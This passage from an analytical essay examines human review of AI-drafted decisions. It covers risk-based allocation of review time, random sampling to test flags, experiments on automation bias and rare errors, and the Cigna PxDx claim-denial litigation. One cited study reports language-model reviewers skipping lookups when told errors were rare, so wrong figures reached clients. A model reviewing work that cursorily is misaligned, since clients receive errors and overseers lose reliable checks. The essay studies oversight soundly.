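| Each minute catches the same, up to six | 5.4 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| Reviews under two minutes catch nothing | 0 | 10.3 | 3.4 |

With the checklist, a good flag more than doubles the number of errors caught, and a useless flag doesn't reduce it. With the two-minute start, officials who review every draft equally formally satisfy the duty but catch no errors. If they skipped 100 drafts at random and spent two minutes on each of the other 900, they would catch 10.2 errors. A rule requiring equal review of all 1,000 drafts would therefore prevent them from finding half the errors.

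A count of errors also gives a small underpayment the same weight as a refusal that leaves a family with no income. Suppose each error in a flagged draft does ten units of harm and each other error does one. The 12 errors in flagged drafts and the eight others would then do 128 units of harm in total. Equal review would prevent 68 of those units, and the tiered plan would prevent 105.

The tiered plan can prevent more harm than equal review even if the flag doesn't predict errors at all. With four errors among the flagged drafts and 16 elsewhere, total harm is 56 units. Equal review prevents 30 of those units and tiering prevents 39, although tiering catches fewer errors. The office could create such a flag by marking every refusal. California's rule for health insurers similarly reserves its protection for decisions that could deprive a patient of care.

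### Where the next minute should go

The choice between six minutes and 45 seconds was arbitrary, and a simple rule improves on it. Let p be the probability that a draft contains an error and h the harm the error would do. A review of t minutes prevents an expected harm of p × h × 0.9(1 − e^(−t/2)). Differentiating with respect to t shows how much harm a little more time would prevent, per minute:

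0.45 × p × h × e^(−t/2)

The official should spend each minute of review where it prevents the most expected harm. If another minute on one draft would prevent more harm than the last minute spent on a second draft, the official should move that minute to the first. Once no such move is left, another minute would prevent the same expected harm on every draft under review. Drafts whose first minute of review would prevent less harm than that get no time.

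In the office, 6 per cent of flagged drafts and 1 per cent of the others contain an error. If every error does equal harm and every draft has had 1.8 minutes of review, the next minute is worth six times as much on a flagged draft. But the tiered plan shifts too much time to flagged drafts. Once they have had six minutes and the others 45 seconds, the next minute is worth more than twice as much on an unflagged draft. An extra minute is worth the same on either kind when flagged drafts get about 4.7 minutes and the rest get 1.1. With this split, officials catch 12.8 errors if the flag works and 9.3 if it is useless, more than under the tiered plan in both cases. An office that isn't sure its flag works should divide review time more evenly.

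Braga's search problem has a similar answer. A search team has two hours to cover four areas of equal size. If the target is equally likely to be in any of them, splitting the time evenly gives a 39 per cent chance of finding it. If the probabilities are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, an even split still gives 39 per cent, while spending both hours in the most likely area gives only 35. The best of the six plans Braga compares gives 45 per cent. It skips the least likely area and divides the time among the other three in proportion to their probabilities.

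Equal review is best when two conditions hold. First, every draft has the same expected harm, or officials can't tell which drafts have more. Second, each extra minute on a draft catches less than the one before, beginning with the first minute. The two-minute start breaks the second condition, so equal review can fail completely even when nobody knows which drafts are risky. When both conditions hold, sorting drafts by risk can only make things worse, and spreading the time evenly is the sensible way to comply with a blanket duty.

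The rule also implies that reviewers should skip more drafts when they are busier. Bartolucci and Vivo work this out for a reviewer who judges each draft's risk at a glance and whose time on one draft delays all the others. The reviewer should check a draft only if its risk is above a threshold, which rises with congestion. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 per cent. The reviewer then passes many drafts that they would have checked in quieter conditions, even though more of the drafts are bad. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a perfectly rational reviewer would do this, without any lapse of attention or excessive trust in the machine. Training people to resist automation bias would therefore not remove the problem.

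The same thing can happen in the benefits office. Suppose only two officials come to work, leaving 720 minutes for review. Under the rule, they spend nearly all of it on the flagged drafts, about 3.6 minutes each, and almost none on the other 800. They catch 9.0 errors, compared with 5.4 if they spread the time equally. A blanket duty would forbid the more effective plan, unless the office let claims wait. But if the flag missed some group of claimants altogether, their drafts would go unchecked for as long as the shortage lasted.

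### Testing the flag with a random sample

An office can't judge its flag by the errors officials find, because they check flagged drafts more carefully. In the earlier example of a useless flag, officials spend six minutes on each flagged draft and 45 seconds on each of the others. Both groups have errors in 2 per cent of drafts, but officials find errors in 1.7 per cent of the flagged drafts and only 0.6 per cent of the others. A manager who saw that flagged drafts appeared nearly three times as risky would probably conclude that the flag works and might rely on it even more.

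To test the flag properly, officials have to choose some unflagged drafts at random and check them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. Suppose they check 20 a day for six minutes each, which takes 120 minutes. If the flag is useless, they will find errors at the same rate in both groups. If it works as well as in the first example, they will find errors in 5.1 per cent of the flagged drafts and 0.9 per cent of the sampled ones. If the time comes out of the 45-second reviews, officials will miss about one more error a week, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of finding out whether the arrangement makes sense.

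However, the office will need several weeks of samples to judge whether the flag works. Officials will find no errors in the day's sample 84 per cent of the time if the flag works and 71 per cent of the time if it is useless, so a single day without errors is very weak evidence that it works. After ten weeks they will have sampled 1,000 drafts and should have found about nine errors if the flag works and 17 if it is useless, which is a fairly clear difference. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) similarly finds, in an experiment on sets of claims already labelled true or false, that a random partial audit is least informative when nearly everything is right and a few errors are hidden.

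The comparison is also fair only if errors are equally easy to see in both groups. If the unflagged errors are subtler, the sample will make the flag look better than it is. Because reviewers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments, *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) recommends averaging several human judgments for each task. The office could have two officials check each sampled draft separately, which would double the reviewing time.

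The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns it considers suspicious, but it also selects about 15,000 a year by stratified random sampling and examines them almost line by line. It uses the random audits, not the targeted ones, to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train its main risk-scoring system. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) likewise trains its models on about 71,900 random audits rather than the 791,900 targeted ones the IRS also supplied, because the random audits represent all taxpayers.

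Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used IRS data to test selecting only the returns with the highest predicted underreporting. This recovered a lot of tax, but produced substantially wrong estimates of underreporting in the whole population. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias, but wasn't guaranteed to eliminate it. To eliminate it, the researchers propose a lottery in which every return has a known chance of selection and riskier returns have a higher one, then adjusting the estimate for those chances. A benefits office could choose AI drafts for review the same way. A claimant would barely notice an official spending five more minutes on a draft, whereas critics of random tax audits object that those burden honest taxpayers.

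Amsterdam fully replaced its staff's screening of welfare applications with a model during a 2023 pilot, so it could no longer run the two methods side by side on the same applications. The model flagged applications for investigation, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a higher share of the applications it investigated. (The model looked for mistakes by applicants rather than by an AI system, but the sorting problem is the same.) During the pilot, investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would find a problem barely changed from the old screening, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model also wrongly flagged women more often than men. The city shelved the pilot in November 2023. If staff had kept screening a random share of applications the old way, the city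 could have compared the two methods directly.

### When the load keeps growing

So far the office has received the same number of drafts every day. In fields where anyone can submit as much as they like, the load may grow every year. Naito shows that hiring at a steady rate can't keep up forever, because the load grows by a percentage of its current size while hiring adds the same number of review hours each year.

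Suppose a patent office starts with 100 hours of review work a week and capacity for 200. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, it reaches 130 hours a week after one year, 169 after two and 220 after three. With fixed staffing, the work exceeds capacity after about 2.6 years. If the office adds 30 hours of weekly capacity each year, it keeps up for about 4.7 years. After five years it has capacity for 350 hours a week, but the work has reached 371 and is growing by more than 100 weekly hours a year.

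With fixed staffing, the time that extra capacity buys is easy to calculate. Multiplying capacity by k delays the overload until the load has also grown k times:

delay = ln(k) / ln(1 + g)

Here g is the annual growth rate of the load. At 30 per cent growth, each doubling of capacity delays the overload by ln(2)/ln(1.3), or 2.6 years, but requires twice as many new reviewers as the doubling before it. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load would delay the overload by only 11.4 years if growth then continued at the same rate. Slowing the growth works better. If the load grew by 15 per cent a year instead of 30, the patent office with fixed staffing could keep up for about five years instead of 2.6.

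Naito therefore wants institutions to limit what enters review without judging its content, since that would either take up reviewers' time or depend on another fallible AI. The proposed design limits submissions per person, caps the hours that reviewers spend, and estimates each item's burden from things a computer can count, such as pages and patent claims. Unusually heavy submissions would require extra effort, such as waiting a few hours in person at an office. The cap keeps reviews thorough, but work above it has to wait or stay out.

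In simulations using assumed ranges for growth and capacity, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if people learned to evade the burden score within about six years. Naito suspects they might learn within one or two, which would make the limits on submissions the more dependable part of the design. Naito also acknowledges that waiting in person would be hard on people who have disabilities or live far from an office, and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

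*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as the cost of automating work falls exponentially, people's limited time to verify the results becomes the main limit on economic growth. Better AI doesn't necessarily remove this limit. In an example of Naito's, AI-assisted development triples the number of applications to a regulator while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half.

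The mathematics doesn't show whether or when any real institution will be overwhelmed. Naito calls V × L ≤ C an uncalibrated hypothesis. Nobody has measured a patent office's capacity in these terms, and the evidence that submissions are multiplying is much stronger than the evidence that each one takes longer to review. If the time per item stays constant, a firm limit on submissions is enough to stop total review time from growing.

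The result also requires the load to keep growing faster than capacity for more than a few years. A surge while people adopt AI would strain reviewers, but it would not produce endless compound growth. Such growth is even less likely at the benefits office, because the number of claimants limits its caseload. Review capacity might also grow each year. If volume grew by 30 per cent a year, better tools could keep the load constant by cutting the time for each review by 23 per cent a year, but only if the shorter reviews caught as many errors as before.

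## What experiments show about hurried reviewers

The benefits office example used an invented curve to set how many errors a shorter review would miss. Real reviewers are harder to predict because lack of time is only one reason they miss errors. They may also trust the machine too much, stop expecting errors because errors are rare, or be tired. Whatever the reason, the record shows only that an official approved the draft.

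More reviewer hours would deal directly with the first cause. We can't tell from most experiments whether extra hours would help with the other three, because the researchers gave everyone the same amount of time.

### Fewer hours for the same patent application

The best evidence on review time comes from reviewers who were not checking AI output. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied about 9,000 US patent examiners and 1.4 million applications filed from 2001 and decided by 2012. The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the pay grades, so each promotion cuts the hours they get per application by 10 to 15 per cent. For an AI invention, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the hours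 fall from 19.7 to 10.2.

Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't receive better inventions. Yet the same examiners granted a larger share of applications as their review hours fell. Their grant rate was 2.8 percentage points higher at GS-9 than at GS-7, and 19 points higher at GS-14. Across all examiners, the Patent Office granted 68 per cent of applications. The total rise shrinks to about 11 points after accounting for years of experience, and to about 9 among examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14 during the study.

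Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several older documents. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to refuse it must grant it, and running out of time therefore favours the applicant. Time pressure similarly favours approval in the benefits office, because correcting a draft takes longer than approving it.

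Examiners may also become more lenient because the last two promotions let them sign off on some or all of their own work, but grant rates rose at the earlier promotions too. By GS-13, before examiners gain any signing authority, the rate was 13.5 points above its GS-7 level, or 5 points after accounting for experience. Age alone doesn't seem to make examiners more lenient either, because their grant rates drifted back down during their years at GS-14.

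The main weakness is that nobody re-examined the extra patents to see which were wrongly granted. Frakes and Wasserman relied on indirect signs of quality: owners were generally less likely to renew the patents that examiners issued after a promotion, and later inventors cited them less. The study also concerns reviews lasting hours or days, so we can't use it to estimate how error rates change with review time for an official who has two minutes.

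### Wrong advice with no clock running

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion rated the mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

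| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. So the experiment shows that wrong advice can sway even experts, but not how often this happens in a hospital. The researchers varied the advice but not the time available for review.

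Newer trials use real systems or randomise who gets the bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

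Both groups had 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case, so a difference in time can't explain the gap. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training didn't prevent the gap, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3 per cent of those scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3 per cent without the marks. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings, although with so few readers that could be luck.

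An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they read unaided and 39 per cent when they used the AI. The same review cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If the same is true of officials, a second official who sees the first one's decision may be no more independent than one who sees the machine's.

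AI assistance can still do more good than harm. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3 per cent), while 477 readings went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. In a large Swedish mammography trial, readers with AI assistance also found more cancers with less reading work. But these gains come from systems that are usually right, and they don't show that reviewers catch the remaining mistakes.

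### A ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted how often an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. They treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level required for a type of genetic test. Experts made this switch in 19 of 280 assisted estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or 7 per cent in each case.

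Hurry did increase the average size of these mistakes, from 19.4 percentage points without the countdown to 27.8 with it. Across all the images, experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

The AI still helped hurried experts overall. Experts working alone were off by 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a hurried expert who relies on a good system may be acting sensibly, but will be further off when the system fails.

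The equal counts of 19 are weak evidence that hurry doesn't make people follow bad advice more often, because so few cases could easily hide a real difference. Rosbach and colleagues also caution that time pressure in a laboratory comes from a pile of cases, not a countdown on one image. They note that some earlier experiments found more reliance under time limits and others found less.

### Checking what language models write

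Language models can cite sources for their answers, which should make the answers easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

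Physicians resisted bad advice much more often when they saw no support for it in the sources. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing sources at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder.

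The finding is a problem for rules that require reviewers to read the source, because these physicians did look at the sources, and in those 23 cases they thought at least one supported a wrong answer. A passage that the model selected to support its own answer isn't fully independent evidence, even if the passage is genuine. A lawyer who reads only the passages an AI tool cites could be misled in the same way, and might need to search separately for opposing authorities.

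Sources helped people work faster and more accurately on a better-defined task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gave an assistant that cites its sources to people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who don't respond. Reviewers who used it were 6 per cent more accurate and took over 25 per cent less time per requirement. Many of the requirements concern what the documents contain, such as whether the request matches the complaint, so a reviewer can settle them by checking the text. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

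People under a deadline may put off checking altogether. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), participants said they put progress ahead of vetting, and reading the AI's output together was the first thing they deferred. The teams logged 33 interactions with AI. They recorded accepting one output, modifying five and rejecting none, and recorded no decision on the other 27. Someone may still have read those 27 outputs, and there was no unhurried group for comparison. One team sensibly banned AI from the design of its experiment, the stage where a mistake would be impossible to undo.

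Some reviewers check too much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which groups oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most participants started by regrading every test themselves and comparing the marks. Some then focused on cases where errors were more likely, such as tests with zero or full marks, or students whom the AI had failed by giving too few points. Regrading everything is thorough, but it uses up all the time that the AI was supposed to save.

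### Errors that almost never occur

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching pictures for a target miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. When targets appear in a tenth of the pictures or fewer, untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Errors in the benefits office are even rarer, appearing in 2 per cent of drafts.

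In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect with 60 people, who each searched 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the searches for some participants and in 50 per cent for others. The 10 per cent group missed the T more often and were quicker to decide it wasn't there. The picture stayed on the screen until they answered, so they had time to keep looking but chose to stop.

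*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Checking a benefits decision is rather different from searching a picture, though, because an official can follow a checklist and recalculate the award. The 40 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to benefits decisions.

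The effect raises the worry that a better AI system will make its reviewers worse. In the benefits office, halving the errors to 10 a day would also halve the number that officials missed, to 4.7, if they stayed as watchful as before. If they caught only 40 per cent of the 10, they would miss six, which is still fewer than the original 9.3. Their detection rate would have to fall to about 7 per cent before as many errors got through as under the old system. It makes sense not to count on reviewers when errors are rare, but that is a poor reason to keep a less accurate system.

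Reviewers may also check less when they wrongly believe that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with language models as the reviewers, so its results are at most a hint about people. When 30 per cent of drafts contained an error but the instructions gave the rate as 3 per cent, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases. When the instructions gave the true rate, the models looked something up in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. An office that exaggerates its system's accuracy to staff may therefore lead them to check less.

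### Wandering minds and tired ones

Dewis and colleagues also interrupted participants after a quarter of the searches to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate and took longer to decide that no target was there. An office that measured diligence by the time spent on each draft could therefore rate inattentive officials as careful.

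This evidence relies on people's own reports of mind wandering, which the researchers couldn't assign at random. Someone who finds the task hard might both let their mind wander and miss targets.

Boredom is also different from fatigue, which should get worse during a shift. The experiment didn't compare rested searchers with tired ones. Sánchez takes it as well known that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, but the main trials in that review vary the AI's help, not the length of the working day. Concern about fatigue is serious enough that the United States limits how many cervical slides one person may screen in a day. An office could measure the effect of fatigue by planting similar errors early and late in a shift and allowing the same time for each draft.

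### Discriminatory advice and twelve assumptions

Some reviewers see the problem and approve the output anyway. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and others received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them. The EDPS's account does not indicate that the researchers varied review time, and more time seems unlikely to change a reviewer's priorities.

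The study appears in the EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight, which lists twelve mistaken assumptions that lawmakers and organisations make. Two are about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person in unusual cases.

Seven concern people and machines together:

- Automation doesn't influence human judgment.
- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system.
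- The supervisor has the authority to decide.
- A person and a machine work better together than either does alone.
- The supervisor has workable means of overriding the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.

The last three are that supervisors know what to do, can do it, and have intentions suited to the role.

The EDPS supports the list largely with accidents and scandals, which show that an assumption can fail but not how often. Experiments support some of the items. The mammography study contradicts the idea that automation doesn't affect human judgment. Results are mixed on whether people and machines do better together. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians in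 the study by Chanda and colleagues, by contrast, clearly did better with a model than without one.

Time mainly affects whether supervisors are able to do the task. The EDPS asks organisations to allow enough time for review and says that the amount depends on the judgment involved. For example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes a moment, but deciding whether it shows a traffic offence takes longer. A single legal minimum review time would be too long for the first task or too short for the second.

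### Trying to make reviewers look harder

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch AI errors, though they are a popular remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

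However, the EDPS also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have a reason to care. The results may conflict because an explanation can point to something a reviewer can quickly check, such as the line on a payslip, or it can just make the answer sound reasonable. The first ought to reduce over-reliance and the second ought to increase it, although these studies didn't set out to compare them.

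A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer has formed an independent opinion, and the EDPS suggests this approach for work that isn't urgent. But physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still abandoned a right answer in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, found that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources whether they consulted it for a first opinion or a second one.

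Judging first also shows when the machine changed someone's mind and whether the change was for the better. But if officials work out every award by hand before opening the draft, the AI system saves them little or no time. The benefits office could reserve this method for the random sample it uses to test its flag.

Software could also make reviewers slow down, for instance by disabling the approve button for a minute, but the closest evidence is discouraging. When Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly in searches for rare targets, the low-prevalence effect persisted. Becker and colleagues report that other researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at, and that this didn't help either. The evidence on having two people search is mixed. Paying people more for rare targets improves detection, but in *Graded prioritisation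 of targets in search* rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

Seeded errors have done better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students do 250 searches with a target in 10 per cent of them, and added 50 more searches containing known targets. After each added search, the screen showed where the target was. Some students got these searches scattered among the real ones, while others got a concentrated block of 50 in which half contained a target. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra searches, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. (An earlier version of the concentrated block, by Wolfe and colleagues, had increased false alarms.)

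The seeds have to resemble the errors reviewers are meant to catch. When students searched for either a T or an O, how much seeding helped them find each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the seeded searches. Further tests suggested that seeds work by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. If a benefits office planted only arithmetic mistakes, its officials might therefore get better at finding those but no better at noticing a misread household.

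Seeds also take review time. Adding them in the same proportion as the experiment would give the benefits office 200 extra drafts a day and cut the average review from 1.8 minutes to 1.5. On the invented curve, officials would then catch 9.5 of the 20 real errors instead of 10.7. The seeds would have to improve detection by about an eighth to make up for the time they take. A few seeds a day would take much less time and still measure detection, though *Counting the Bandages* warns that results from seeded errors can overstate how well reviewers catch natural ones.

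### What extra time would repair

The patent study gives the best reason to expect that more time would help. Examiners needed hours to search for evidence and build a case for refusal, and they did less of both when they had fewer hours. An official who never has time to open the payslips is in a similar position and would probably catch more errors if the office hired enough people.

Extra review time helps less when officials trust the drafts. Suppose the office employs 17 officials, enough for six minutes on every draft, but they accept a third of the drafts unchecked however much time they have. If errors are spread evenly, they will catch about 11.4 of the 20 errors a day instead of 17.1, only slightly more than the 10.7 that five hurried officials catch if they check every draft.

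When reviewers are tired, it matters how the office finds the extra time. Hiring people could shorten everyone's day, whereas overtime would add the same number of minutes when officials are least alert. If officials approve unfair refusals because they think their managers want to save money, the office needs different managers or different instructions.

The benefits office could run an experiment to find out which problem it has. It could randomly allow two minutes for some drafts and six for others, and plant realistic errors in both groups. If the invented curve were right, about 40 drafts with planted errors in each group would usually be enough to show a difference. A clear improvement at six minutes would justify hiring, while similar results would suggest that the officials aren't using the time they already have.

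## Rubber-stamping and whether the duty causes it

Few organisations run experiments like that, so people who think blanket duties cause rubber-stamping mostly argue from how workplaces operate. The argument goes like this:

1. The review load is greater than the review capacity.
2. A missing approval gets someone into trouble, but a shallow one doesn't.
3. Managers keep the volume up instead of hiring reviewers or letting work wait.
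4. Reviewers therefore approve outputs without examining them.

This is plausible in the benefits office. Suppose one in ten wrong decisions leads to a complaint that reaches the official who approved it. An official who approves 1,000 drafts unread lets through all 20 errors and hears of two. An official who spends six minutes on each draft hears of one error for roughly every 3,400 drafts, but takes 100 hours to review 1,000. Managers would notice the slower pace within days but might never notice the difference in complaints.

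A duty to sign off on AI outputs causes people to sign, sometimes without checking them. It is harder to tell whether it also reduces checking, because that depends on what the organisation would have done without the duty.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known case concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022. According to internal company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in two months.

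Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. If not, the software sends the claim to a medical director, who can sign denials in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors didn't see patient records. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 denials took ten seconds.

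One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had reviewed the case individually and still got it wrong, so a slower first review might not have helped.

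Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna Healthcare (2023) said in a press release that PxDx speeds up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* puts the number at about 50 and says the company automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx. Patients have already been treated by the time a claim is reviewed, and their doctors can resubmit it with a corrected code. If the 94 per cent figure held in those two months of 2022, about five million claims went through PxDx, and the medical directors saw only the 300,000 or so that the software had marked for refusal.

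The company also says that PxDx involves no algorithms or AI. Cigna (2025) repeated in court that PxDx is not an "algorithm", but admitted that it had used the process to determine medical necessity. Software that matches codes by fixed rules is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though hardly AI. The label matters little to review, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple program as easily as a complicated one's.

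### The order of 31 March 2025

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other Cigna members sued in July 2023. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that PxDx was just a cheap way to identify claims it had a right to deny, and that its doctors made the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed two of the three claims to go ahead in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, issued on 31 March 2025.

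The first of these concerned the patients' health plans, which allegedly promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna pointed out that the plaintiffs themselves said doctors were using the system. Drozd held that the promise could not mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan. The plaintiffs had therefore adequately alleged that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans.

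The other surviving claim relied on a California statutory rule, older than SB 1120, that only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm, let alone decide the requests themselves.

Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors took 1.2 seconds, or that they failed to review anything. The judge did consider evidence on one point, which showed that the denials three of the six plaintiffs complained about had not gone through PxDx. Those three could not pursue the two surviving claims.

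Two months later, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. They said medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the directors' role "superficial rubber-stamping".

No court has yet decided who is right. Both sides were still gathering evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August 2026, and two named plaintiffs remained. They asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their arguments for a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

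### Where Cigna's workload came from

Cigna's doctors had more cases than they could seriously review. At six minutes each, the time assumed for a benefits decision, 300,000 reviews would take 30,000 hours. A doctor who spent six hours a day on them for 42 working days would work 252 hours, so Cigna would have needed about 119 doctors doing nothing else. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

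However, Cigna largely created this load itself. Muney said the company used to pay many small claims without review, because reviewing them cost more than paying. In 2014, for example, it was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system. Its managers estimated that adding the test to PxDx would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives put the usual cost of processing a denial at a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, ordinary review of those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials would have saved.

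So refusing these claims made financial sense only if the review cost almost nothing. If regulators had insisted on proper review, Cigna's cheapest lawful choice would probably have been to keep paying for the tests. Patients would have had fewer unexpected bills, but employers would have paid for some useless tests. Cigna's doctors were overwhelmed because software produced refusals far faster than they could examine them, not because of the duty to use a doctor.

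### Who notices a shallow review

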